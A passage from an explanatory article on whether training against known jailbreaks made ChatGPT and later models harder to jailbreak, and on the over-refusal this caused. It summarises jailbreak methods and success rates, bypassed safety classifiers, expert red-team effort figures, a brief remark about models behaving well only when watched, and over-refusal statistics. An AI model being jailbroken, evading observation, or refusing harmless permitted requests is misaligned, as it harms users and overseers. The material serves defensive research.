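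The jailbreaks that OpenAI had stopped are much harder to identify. The two oldest of the large families date only from 8 January 2023, and the collection has fewer than ten jailbreaks from December 2022. People also tend to keep sharing the jailbreaks that work. If OpenAI stopped a dozen in the first weeks, users probably dropped them, and researchers who began collecting later would probably have missed them.

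The researchers also tested the model through the API, without the website's filter or any hidden instructions. A jailbreak that worked on the March snapshot might therefore have failed on the website the same day, and OpenAI could have made ChatGPT harder to jailbreak that winter through changes that aren't in any snapshot.

### Fewer posts about jailbreaks

The remaining evidence is what people said in public. Some press reports described jailbreak incidents as becoming less common. A reporter who relied on users' posts could have got the same impression if people had just lost interest, so a count over a longer period is more useful.

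In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 137,154 posts by topic. The posts came from the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit and ran from December 2022 to November 2025. Posts about jailbreak prompts or techniques peaked at 3.8% of all posts in March 2023 and had fallen to 0.4% by November 2025. Posts about role-playing jailbreaks also peaked in March 2023, at 2.0%, and ended at 0.3%, though that decline was not statistically significant.

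Posts about jailbreaks on the forum peaked at the end of the four months in which OpenAI had been training on jailbreaks, so there is no sign on the forum that jailbreaks were becoming rarer during that time. The peak doesn't show that they were becoming more effective either, since people may post more about jailbreaks because the old ones have failed.

The long decline afterwards is consistent with jailbreaking becoming harder, but it has other possible causes. Dai and colleagues stress that posts reflect what users find worth posting, which depends heavily on novelty. Posts about programming and songwriting with ChatGPT also declined, even though ChatGPT could still write code. Complaints about censorship and content policy made up 5.9% of posts in January 2023 and still made up 5.4% in November 2025, so users had not come to accept the restrictions.

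Many of the people who shared jailbreaks had also moved to other forums and websites. A separate Reddit forum for jailbreaks gained 12,800 members in its first six months. Until August 2023, most of the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected each month came from Reddit and Discord, but from September more than three quarters came from websites such as FlowGPT. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their jailbreaks publicly, to avoid detection. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit.

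## Can training on known jailbreaks catch up with new ones?

Known jailbreaks had mostly stopped working on GPT-3.5 by November 2023, but anyone who wanted a forbidden answer needed only one jailbreak that still worked. OpenAI could get ahead of jailbreakers only if each fix also stopped some jailbreaks that nobody had written yet.

### How the training worked

Heaven described OpenAI's method in March 2023. One chatbot plays the adversary and writes text meant to make another chatbot break its usual constraints. When an attack succeeds, OpenAI adds it to ChatGPT's training data, in the hope that the model learns to ignore such attacks. A full round would go roughly like this:

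1. The attacking model writes a prompt.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A person or a classifier decides whether the answer breaks the rules.
4. If it does, someone supplies the answer that the target should have given, and the pair joins the training data.
5. OpenAI retrains the target, and the attacker starts again on the new version.

Heaven's account describes the attack and the addition to the training data. The method could hardly work without the other steps, but OpenAI has not published how it carried them out.

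An attacking chatbot can write thousands of prompts overnight, so OpenAI could find some jailbreaks before any user did. But the chatbot tends to write attacks that resemble text it has already seen, and an attack that the judge in step 3 misses never reaches the training data. Users were less predictable, which is one reason OpenAI also trained on the jailbreaks they found.

Jan Leike predicted that this training would make much jailbreaking "a lot more difficult", though it might never end it. If new jailbreaks kept appearing but each took longer to find, that would not contradict his prediction.

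### A model of the race

A small model, with invented numbers, shows what OpenAI needed. Let S be the number of working jailbreaks, p the share of them that each update closes, and n the number of new ones that users find before the next update. Then

S after an update = (1 − p) × S before it + n

The number of working jailbreaks stops changing when the update closes as many as users add, which happens at S = n/p. The table follows three cases, each starting with 20 working jailbreaks.

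| Case | Start | Update 1 | Update 2 | Update 3 | Update 4 | Tends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half closed, 20 new ones each time | 20 | 30 | 35 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 40 |
| 90% closed, 20 new ones each time | 20 | 22 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| Half closed, new ones halve each time (10, 5, 2.5, …) | 20 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 6.3 | 0 |

Closing old jailbreaks faster lowers the number of working jailbreaks in the long run, but never below n, the number users find between updates. Even if every update closed every known jailbreak, users would find another 20 before the next one. The number tends to zero only if fixes keep making new jailbreaks rarer, however fast OpenAI closes old ones. The snapshot results from 2023 are mostly evidence about p, the rate at which updates close known jailbreaks.

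The model counts all jailbreaks equally and doesn't include the effort needed to find them. If each idea a user tries has a chance q of working, the user needs 1/q attempts on average, and n equals q times the total number of attempts by all users. With 200 attempts and a one-in-ten chance, users find 20 jailbreaks. If a fix cuts the chance to one in 400 while the growing audience makes 8,000 attempts, they again find 20, but each takes 40 times as many attempts. Leike would then have been right about the difficulty, even though a count of jailbreaks online would have shown no change.

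### Why a fix may not carry over

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two reasons why models trained to refuse remain open to jailbreaks.

"Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?" calls the first kind of failure competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests, and a prompt can make refusing conflict strongly with the first two aims. InstructGPT's training method has this conflict built in, because it penalises drift from an earlier model and mixes in pre-training text, and both pull the model back towards one that would have answered. Training on one jailbreak teaches the model to refuse that prompt, but another prompt can create the conflict again.

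The second is mismatched generalisation. A model learns from a much wider variety of text in its original training than in the safety training that teaches it to refuse, so it has abilities that the safety training didn't cover. If a request takes a form that the model can follow but that resembles nothing in its safety training, the model may answer it.

On this account, a more capable model can be easier to jailbreak in some ways, because each new ability needs its own safety training. When Wei and colleagues disguised requests in one particular way, GPT-3.5 gave a confused response in 91% of attempts and a forbidden answer in only 3%. GPT-4 could interpret the disguised requests, and gave a forbidden answer in 34%. GPT-4 did better against a popular role-playing jailbreak, answering 75% of requests compared with 97% for GPT-3.5. In terms of the model above, a new version can close old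 jailbreaks but also raise n.

To test their account, the researchers used it to design jailbreaks. They tried 30 methods, including a control with no jailbreak, on 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's red-teaming, and labelled the answers by hand. Developers had used such requests to guide safety training, so the models should have been especially likely to refuse these.

| Method | GPT-4 answered | Claude v1.3 answered |
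|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Popular role-playing jailbreak | 75% | 0% |
| Best single method for each model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

They then tried the three best methods on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks. Neither model would answer these requests when asked plainly. At least one of the three methods worked on 96% of them with GPT-4 and on 99% with Claude. The researchers also checked that the methods worked for the reason they had proposed. When they used innocuous wording in place of the wording meant to create the conflict, one method's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. When they reversed the instructions in another method, its success rate fell from 25% to zero.

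The paper's closest test of training on known jailbreaks is its results for Claude. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, the most common type of jailbreak in circulation. Wei and colleagues report that every role-playing attack failed on it, although their table shows one succeeding about 9% of the time. Claude even refused a harmless request placed inside a role-playing jailbreak, as GPT-3.5 would do that November. Anthropic had blocked nearly all role-playing attacks, but attackers could still get answers to all 32 requests with other jailbreaks, so the researchers concluded that targeted training is not enough.

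The 100% figure counts a request as answered if any of 28 methods worked, but a single method did nearly as well as all 28 together. Counting this way can produce a high figure even when each method is weak. If 28 independent methods each succeeded 10% of the time, at least one would succeed 95% of the time.

The strongest methods were combinations of simpler ones, which are hard to cover with training examples. Ten simple techniques give 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more. Nobody can put every combination in the training data, so the model has to generalise from individual techniques to combinations of them. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) hypothesises that techniques a model resists one at a time can work when an attacker combines them.

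Wei and colleagues doubted that larger models and more data would solve either problem. They recommended safeguards as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a simple filter can't flag a disguised request that it can't read. They could not see OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data, so they had to infer both causes from the models' behaviour. A conflict between objectives explains why some jailbreaks will always exist, but not how rare they could become. To find that out, we need to measure how much effort a jailbreak takes over several rounds of fixes.

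### What 6,000 examples bought

In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to train a story-writing model to leave out violence, however suggestive the prompt. Scott Alexander described the project in his newsletter, Astral Codex Ten, and returned to it soon after ChatGPT's release. He wrote that Redwood had to find and penalise 6,000 different wrong responses to halve the number of wrong responses per unit of time, and that the training never became impossible for clever prompt writers to get around.

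Halving the number of failures per unit of time means doubling the average time between them, so this is a measure of effort of the kind that Leike's forecast needs. Alexander guessed that another 6,000 examples might halve the rate again, without its ever reaching zero. If that pattern held, the rate after N examples would be

failure rate = starting rate × (1/2)^(N / 6,000)

After 60,000 examples, or ten halvings, failures would be about a thousand times rarer than at the start. OpenAI had millions of users and could certainly collect 60,000 examples, but each halving makes the next batch harder to collect. If each batch takes twice as long to find as the one before, ten batches take 1,023 times as long as the first alone. Setting chatbots to attack each other is attractive because it makes searching much easier.

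The formula is only a guess from a single halving, and Redwood's problem was narrower than OpenAI's. Redwood wanted to remove one kind of content from stories, while OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to refuse many kinds of request and still be helpful and truthful. Alexander expected these goals to conflict. Penalising unhelpful answers can produce more false ones, and penalising false ones can produce more offensive ones. He thought careless training would move the model from one of these faults to the next and eventually back to the first.

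Alexander nevertheless expected OpenAI to get most of what it wanted. He thought ChatGPT might eventually become about as secure as ordinary software, which "Mossad and a few obsessives" can still break but everyone else uses as intended.

### Learning from one example

Thousands of examples are a lot to collect for each new jailbreak. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how well a developer could block a whole type of jailbreak after seeing only a few examples of it, or even one. They had given up on building a model that resists every jailbreak, noting that attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release.

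The researchers took six jailbreaking strategies from published research and gave their defences one or a few successful examples of each. A language model then wrote 1,000 imitations for each strategy, aimed at different harmful requests, a step the researchers call proliferation. Their best defence used the imitations and a set of harmless prompts to train a classifier that checks each prompt before it reaches the main model. They tested this classifier with three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

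After the defence was given one example of each strategy, new attacks of the same kind succeeded over 240 times less often. To imitate attackers who adapt to a fix, the researchers also tested altered versions of each strategy that the defence had not been given. These succeeded over 15 times less often.

The gap between the two figures shows how much protection is lost when attackers adapt, and it depended heavily on the defence. Another of the five defences filtered out prompts using text patterns written by a language model. It also cut the original attacks more than 15-fold after one example, but lost much more of its effect on the altered ones. A developer who tested this filter only on jailbreaks already seen would have overestimated its protection against altered versions.

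Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the researchers trained the classifier on the examples alone, repeated to make up the same amount of data, attacks of both kinds together succeeded 12% of the time. With the full set of imitations, this fell to about 1.3%. Writing more imitations helped more than using a better model to write them.

This is the best evidence that one fix can stop jailbreaks nobody has written yet. But the altered attacks were all variants of strategies the defence had seen, and the experiment did not include a new, seventh strategy. It therefore shows that n can fall within a family, but not whether users would find new families as often as before. Peng and colleagues also warned that attackers who know how the system responds may design strategies around it.

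The researchers also assumed that the developer would notice the first successful jailbreak, because someone could recognise harmful answers after the fact, even if not quickly enough to block them. A developer can't imitate an attack it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI's early Moderation endpoint would have missed much of what jailbreaks produced.

The classifier refused only slightly more harmless prompts than before. This result makes it look slightly better than it is, because the harmless prompts came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI's Moderation endpoint and another filter had already screened. That screening probably removed the borderline requests that a classifier is most likely to refuse by mistake.

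### Closing a reported jailbreak in 2026

Anthropic went through a loop of this kind in public in June 2026. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers meant to block its use in cyberattacks. Amazon researchers bypassed them and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone.

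According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. However, the classifier also flags more harmless requests in routine programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July. The episode lasted 19 days, about as long as the interval between OpenAI's announced updates to ChatGPT in its first two months.

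Sources disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. Schneier (2026) stressed its speed in his headline, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*. Anthropic replied, in effect, that little harmful material had got through. In its tests, weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model could write the same demonstration. It had also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a small breach would let through only material from this "safety margin". The argument is reasonable, but it comes from the company whose product was off the market. The 99% figure also covers only the technique in the report. Anthropic published no figure for altered versions, which the pattern filter of Peng and colleagues had handled badly.

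Anthropic doesn't expect the loop to end either. It wrote that making any model fully robust to jailbreaks is "probably impossible", and that it aims to find the major ones before malicious users do. In July it proposed ranking jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work on, how much skill they take to use, and how easily others could obtain them. A jailbreak's rank can drop to 0 even if nobody has fixed it. For example, a jailbreak that revealed a famous software flaw in December 2021 would have ranked as severe because no tool could find the flaw then, but every scanner detects it today. A simple count of working jailbreaks, like the S in the model above, doesn't reflect these differences.

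OpenAI still uses the method Heaven described, but has added other safeguards. For GPT-5.6, it used what it calls intensive automated red-teaming to find universal jailbreaks, which work across many harmful requests, and extended its safeguards to cover them. It also added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as well as its text. For GPT-6 Astra, it trained the model itself further. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that gets through fell by a factor of nearly five in one generation.

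Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tested it against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, and then against its newest automated attackers. The first test measures how many old jailbreaks OpenAI has closed and kept closed, and the second measures how easily an attacker finds new ones, which are the two quantities in the model. OpenAI reports that Astra was significantly more robust in its tests, but the 91.5% is a single figure, and it is not clear how much of it comes from jailbreaks that had already guided the training.

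### How much effort a jailbreak takes now

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025, on requests about biological weapons and similar misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak the earlier system and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, to jailbreak the later one. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

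Part of that gap arose because the earlier system's developer had not blocked a known jailbreak. The expert broke that system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system. Seven hours is therefore a fair measure of how long a new jailbreak took in 2025, while ten minutes mainly shows how long it took to apply an old one.

Progress was also uneven. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said in a talk that the same model could take about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful requests. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours (rough figures from Davies, *State of Jailbreaks*). So a user can post an easy jailbreak for insults even if the company accurately reports that the same model has strong protection against bioweapons.

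Davies attributes the gains more to money and work than to smarter models. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks in a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. This is evidence against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent model would recognize jailbreaks by itself. The gains are also hard to credit to adversarial training in particular, because companies added separate classifiers, live monitoring and new training methods over the same period.

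In AISI's newest results, the time needed to find a universal jailbreak does not keep rising. The Decoder reported that in 2026 AISI researchers took six hours to develop one for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's list. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives the same figure for OpenAI's newest chatbot that May. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. A summary of OpenAI's system card by the security vendor Penligent adds that OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks and that AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

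Defences may have improved between 2025 and 2026, even though the time needed to break them went from seven hours to six. The first figure is for biology and the second for hacking, and the attackers had also improved. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a system becomes three times as hard to break while its attackers become three times as fast, the time needed to break it stays the same. Davies said that his team had met every advance by defenders with more sophisticated attacks, and he thought the field was a long way from solving the problem against dedicated adversaries.

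FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures the cost in dollars. It split known jailbreaks into their component ideas and built a toolkit that recombines them automatically, then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The table shows FAR.AI's results alongside AISI's.

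| System | Kind of request | Effort to find a universal jailbreak | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | AISI |
| System released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | AISI |
| Grok 4.5 | Cyber | $24 | FAR.AI |
| Grok 4.5 | All domains tested | $58 | FAR.AI |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Chemical, biological or cyber attacks | Under $300 | FAR.AI |
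| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | All domains tested | None found; estimated above $14,000 | FAR.AI |

FAR.AI's dollar figures estimate what it would cost to find the first jailbreak. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the technical report, explains why FAR.AI did not simply divide its spending by the number of jailbreaks it found. If $1,000 of testing turns up 100 jailbreaks, the average is $10 each, but an attacker might spend hundreds of dollars finding the first one if all 100 are minor variants of the same idea. FAR.AI's automatic grader also missed 21 of the 85 Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had judged harmful, so Gemini may be cheaper to break than the table suggests.

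GPT-5.6 held out against FAR.AI's toolkit, although AISI had broken it in every round before launch. These results can both be right because OpenAI mitigated the attacks that AISI reported before the model came out, and because FAR.AI's figures are for a low-effort attacker who only recombines popular techniques, while AISI's experts invent new ones. FAR.AI also found that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. The best-defended models seem to resist the easy recombinations that Wei and colleagues found so effective in 2023, but a skilled person with a free day could still get through.

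This is close to what Leike predicted, but it arrived two to three years later and in only some products. It also took more than the adversarial training he was talking about. The companies that did best had added classifiers and monitoring around the model, so we can't tell from their results how far adversarial training would have got by itself.

### When harder is enough

Whether a jailbreak that takes seven hours is rare enough depends on what someone could do with it. Peng and colleagues argue that quick fixes work best when each failure does little damage, or when an attacker needs a long series of answers to do anything serious. The developer then has time to notice the jailbreak and block it. Quick fixes work badly if a single answer can cause great harm.

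By that standard, ChatGPT in its first few months was a good candidate for learning from failures, because GPT-3.5 already gave developers the same kinds of unwanted output. Alexander agreed that the approach suited ChatGPT and its next few successors, but objected that it "falls apart" once even one failure would be disastrous. He thought it would also fail with a system that could behave well while watched, because developers can't collect examples of failures that happen only when they aren't looking.

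AISI makes a more modest case for strong safeguards. Other developers will eventually build equally capable models more cheaply, and some of those models will have weak protection or none. But keeping the most advanced systems hard to break delays when dangerous abilities become cheap and widespread. AISI calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", which governments and companies can use to prepare.

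The delay lasts only as long as every sufficiently capable model is well defended. An attacker who would have to spend $14,000 on Claude Fable 5 can choose Grok 4.5 instead. FAR.AI also found the ideas behind some of the successful jailbreaks on public forums and in code repositories, where anyone can find them in about fifteen minutes.

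## What did the updates cost in helpfulness?

Blocking jailbreaks makes a chatbot less helpful if it also starts refusing harmless requests more often (over-refusal). OpenAI admitted in the winter of 2022–23 that ChatGPT over-refused, but it didn't publish how often. The evidence is much better for GPT-4 and later models.

### Moving the line

Suppose ChatGPT receives 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful, and can judge each one only by how suspicious it looks. The counts below are invented.

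| How suspicious the request looks | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 850 |
| Slightly | 8 | 70 |
| Fairly | 15 | 25 |
| Very | 25 | 5 |

If ChatGPT refuses only the very suspicious requests, it refuses 25 harmful ones and 5 harmless ones. If it also refuses the fairly suspicious ones, it refuses 40 harmful and 30 harmless requests in total. Adding the slightly suspicious ones raises the totals to 48 harmful and 100 harmless. Extending refusals to fairly suspicious requests therefore rejects fewer than two more harmless requests for each additional harmful one, while extending them to slightly suspicious requests rejects nearly nine.

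A jailbreak makes a harmful request look less suspicious. For example, someone who wants ideas for crimes can claim to be writing a novel, which makes the request look like one from a real novelist. OpenAI can block it by having ChatGPT refuse more requests that look similar, but then ChatGPT also refuses to help some real novelists.

The alternative is to teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose that training lets it recognise 60 of the 70 slightly suspicious harmless requests as harmless, and 20 of the 25 fairly suspicious ones. It can then refuse everything else that looks at least slightly suspicious, which stops 48 harmful requests and turns away 20 harmless ones. It thus stops more harmful requests and turns away fewer harmless ones than the middle setting did before.

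### What OpenAI admitted

OpenAI wrote in its launch post for ChatGPT that the model sometimes made up plausible answers, and that training it to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Part of the difficulty is that trainers can't see which questions the model can answer correctly. If a trainer demonstrates admitting ignorance on a question the model could have answered, the model learns to decline too often. This tradeoff concerned factual accuracy, and it existed before OpenAI had fixed any of the jailbreaks that users found after launch.

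OpenAI promised fewer refusals with the December update, so it evidently regarded some of them as mistakes. The problem remained on 16 February 2023, after all three announced improvements for free users, when OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT sometimes "refuses outputs that it shouldn't" and sometimes fails to refuse when it should. OpenAI believed it could improve on both, which would require a model better at distinguishing requests it should refuse from those it should answer.

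OpenAI was responding mainly to complaints about political bias and offensive answers, and it did not mention jailbreaks. It promised to give reviewers clearer instructions about bias and controversial figures. It also planned to let users customise ChatGPT's behaviour within limits, which would help where people disagree about whether a refusal is a mistake. Without over-refusal rates for December and February, we can't tell whether the problem grew or shrank.

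### What outsiders measured

David Rozado's political questionnaires are the only repeated test of refusals across the dated versions, and they cover very little. The 9 January version newly refused parts of the Pew quiz but completed the other 14 questionnaires in *The Political Biases of ChatGPT*, so it had not stopped answering political questions in general. Rozado often added an instruction to choose one of the listed answers, which pushed the model to take a side. OpenAI told reviewers to avoid taking a position on controversial topics, so it may have wanted the new refusals.

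People can also disagree about whether the updates made ChatGPT less helpful. After his second round of tests in December, Rozado praised ChatGPT for "striving for neutrality" and trying to give arguments for both sides, according to The Decoder. Someone who wanted help thinking about a policy might prefer that to a plain answer, but it would not suit someone trying to complete a questionnaire.

In *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Reuter and Schulze (2023) studied refusals by sending ChatGPT 1,000 questions from Quora, a question-and-answer website, and labelling the replies by hand. Quora had classified 400 of the questions as sincere and 600 as insincere, meaning the writer wanted to shock, offend or make a statement. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones. The sincere questions it declined included one about how destructive a bomb made from all the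 world's uranium would be, though nobody could use the answer to do harm.

The remaining 7%, about 28 questions, is only a rough measure of over-refusal. Reuter and Schulze found that replies ranged gradually from compliance to refusal, so they had to choose a cutoff. They counted a reply as a refusal if it answered a more acceptable question instead or contradicted an assumption in the question, though correcting a false assumption can be the most helpful response. Of the 646 replies they counted as refusals across all 1,706 prompts in their study, only 346 were outright rejections.

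They also trained programs to predict from the wording of a question whether ChatGPT would refuse it. The best program was right 76% of the time, compared with about 70% for always guessing that ChatGPT would comply. Users probably also found refusals hard to predict.

The study can't show what the winter updates changed, because the researchers used OpenAI's API, which first offered ChatGPT's model in March. They suggested comparing snapshots as future work. Frieder and colleagues compared the two January versions and found no loss of mathematical ability, but even a cautious model is unlikely to refuse a mathematics exercise.

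The change to GPT-3.5 Turbo in February and March probably made ChatGPT's ordinary answers better overall, judging by indirect evidence from OpenAI. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it reported that human labellers preferred GPT-4's answers to those of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 61.1% of prompts, and to those of another GPT-3.5 model on 70.2%. If these preferences follow the formula that OpenAI used for reward models, people would prefer Turbo to the other GPT-3.5 model about 60% of the time. But OpenAI had removed prompts with disallowed or sensitive content from the comparison, and over-refusal is most likely on prompts close to these.

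### How OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse less

An early version of GPT-4 refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes, on the grounds that cigarettes are harmful. The version OpenAI released in March 2023 responded that it could not endorse smoking, then suggested discount shops and duty-free purchases. In another of OpenAI's examples, an early version answered a question about making a bomb with an overview of the steps. If the same early version refused the cigarette question and answered the bomb question, making it more or less cautious overall could not have fixed both errors. OpenAI attributed both kinds of error partly to incomplete instructions for the people who ranked answers.

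To correct them, OpenAI relied on GPT-4's rubric-based grades, a technique it called rule-based reward models. Each grade added a second reward to the score from the ordinary reward model. In simplified form,

total reward = r + w × g

where r is the ordinary score, g is +1 if the answer is of the right kind for the prompt and −1 if it is not, and w is the weight of the rule. Suppose that the ordinary reward model has picked up too much caution from its labellers, and gives a refusal of the cigarette question 2 points and a useful answer 1 point. With w at 1, the refusal drops to 1 and the useful answer rises to 2, so training now favours the answer. The rule starts to win once w exceeds 0.5.

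OpenAI chose the weights so that the rules would overcome unwanted preferences in the reward model, and rewrote some of the training data that conflicted with the rules. It also added artificial demonstrations of the refusal style it wanted. These made the model more likely to refuse in that style, which mattered because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model sometimes produces.

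*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) gives an example of the rules OpenAI's researchers had in mind. When the model should refuse a request outright, a short apology and a statement that it can't help earn the top score of 7. An answer loses a point for each fault, such as a judgemental tone, and gets 1 if it contains disallowed content. The method breaks such rules into simple true-or-false statements about an answer and fits a reward to them.

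These rewards would not help much if every training prompt containing the word "bomb" were dangerous, because the model could earn the full reward by refusing whenever it saw the word. OpenAI therefore had its models rewrite disallowed requests into what it called boundary prompts, which were as similar as possible to the originals but asked for nothing disallowed. It then used the rule-based rewards to make sure GPT-4 did not refuse them. Because the two kinds of prompt were nearly identical but required opposite responses, the model had to learn from the differences between them.

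OpenAI reported that GPT-4 followed the company's policies on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice, 29% more often than GPT-3.5. It did not separately report how often the models refused harmless requests. In February, it had said it was still researching how to apply rule-based rewards, so the winter updates to the free model may not have used them.

### How often GPT-4 still refused

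*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is a test for over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions that contain alarming words or mention sensitive subjects, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program) or kill time at an airport. It also has 200 unsafe questions with similar wording for comparison. The researchers put both sets to GPT-4 and two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and labelled the answers by hand.

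| Model | Safe questions refused outright | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions refused, wholly or partly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original hidden instructions | 38% | 21.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 without them | 14% | 15.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 36% |
| Mistral 7B with safety instructions | 9.6% | 9.2% | 96.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 99.5% |

GPT-4 handled both safe and unsafe questions better than Mistral did with safety instructions, so it was better at telling them apart. Removing Llama 2's hidden instructions, without retraining the model, cut its outright refusals of safe questions from 38% to 14%.

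Röttger and colleagues think models over-refuse mainly because they are too sensitive to particular words. If "killing" appears in the safety training mostly in dangerous requests, the model may learn to refuse requests because they contain that word. Automatic measurements of refusal can also rely too heavily on particular words. An automatic count of phrases such as "I'm sorry" gave GPT-4 a refusal rate of 13.2% on safe questions, while a hand count gave 8.4%. The automatic method counted a helpful reply as a refusal because it began with condolences for a dead hamster.

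### Were jailbreak fixes to blame?

It is impossible to tell how much of ChatGPT's loss of helpfulness in the winter of 2022–23 came from jailbreak fixes and how much from other training. Over the same period, OpenAI was trying to make ChatGPT more careful about facts, politics and harmful requests, and any of these efforts could lead to a refusal. Some refusals may also have come from hidden instructions. The filter's false positives also reduced helpfulness, independently of the model's training.

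A jailbreak fix should have a more specific side effect, making the model also refuse harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. The November 2023 snapshot, for example, refused simple arithmetic inside known jailbreaks. That behaviour would hardly affect someone who never pasted in a jailbreak. A fix that made the model more likely to refuse any role-play or fiction would affect many more people, but nobody published a test of how the successive winter versions handled requests for harmless stories.

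Röttger and colleagues accept that this wider loss of helpfulness may sometimes be justified. A model that refuses to help stage a massacre for a television show fails a real scriptwriter, but it also makes it harder for people to get harmful help by claiming to be writing a script. GPT-4 seems to have lost little helpfulness in this way. Of 25 safe questions set in contexts such as video games, sport and film, it refused none outright and one in part. Most of its outright refusals were in a separate set of 25 questions about the private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number. It refused 13 of these, which looks more like caution about privacy than a defence against jailbreaks.

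Losses in helpfulness other than refusals are even harder to trace. *Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2023) found that the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the snapshots before and after it, but did worst of the three at classifying text with deliberately altered wording and at choosing between a true answer and an invented one. Stronger defences may have caused these weaker results, but the snapshots also differed in other ways.

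It is easier to identify what caused a loss of helpfulness when a company changes one component at a time. Anthropic's new classifier was separate from its model, so the company could say in June 2026 that the classifier flagged more harmless programming requests. To isolate the effect of jailbreak training in ChatGPT's winter updates, OpenAI would have needed to train two models that differed only in whether their training included jailbreaks, then give both the same harmless requests. It has not published such a comparison.

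### Does more safety still mean more refusals?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose weights are publicly available. They used OR-Bench, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Individual models refused from 0.26% to 40.70% of the harmless prompts. The table shows five of the models, with the share of harmful prompts each answered unsafely.

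| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

The two rates were almost uncorrelated across all 21 models (−0.032). Airavata refused more harmless prompts than any other model and still gave many unsafe answers, while Qwen did well on both measures. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

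The trade-off may still exist. Models differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and these differences can hide what happens when a developer makes any one model stricter. Comparisons of training methods on the same starting models show the trade-off more clearly. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports that an existing method, SafeChain, reduced refusals of harmless requests but gave limited protection against harmful ones. Models trained with another method, R2D, reliably refused harmful requests, but often refused many more harmless ones too. The paper's own method struck a better balance, but models trained with it still refused a noticeable share of harmless requests in some settings.

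*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) likewise describes how strengthening a model's refusal of harmful prompts can make it reject prompts that only look harmful. It proposes first training the model to tell the two apart. Other researchers adjust the model's internal activity while it answers, without changing its training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods work but do not fully explain why a model still rejects harmless requests after training on correctly labelled examples.

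### From refusals to safe completions

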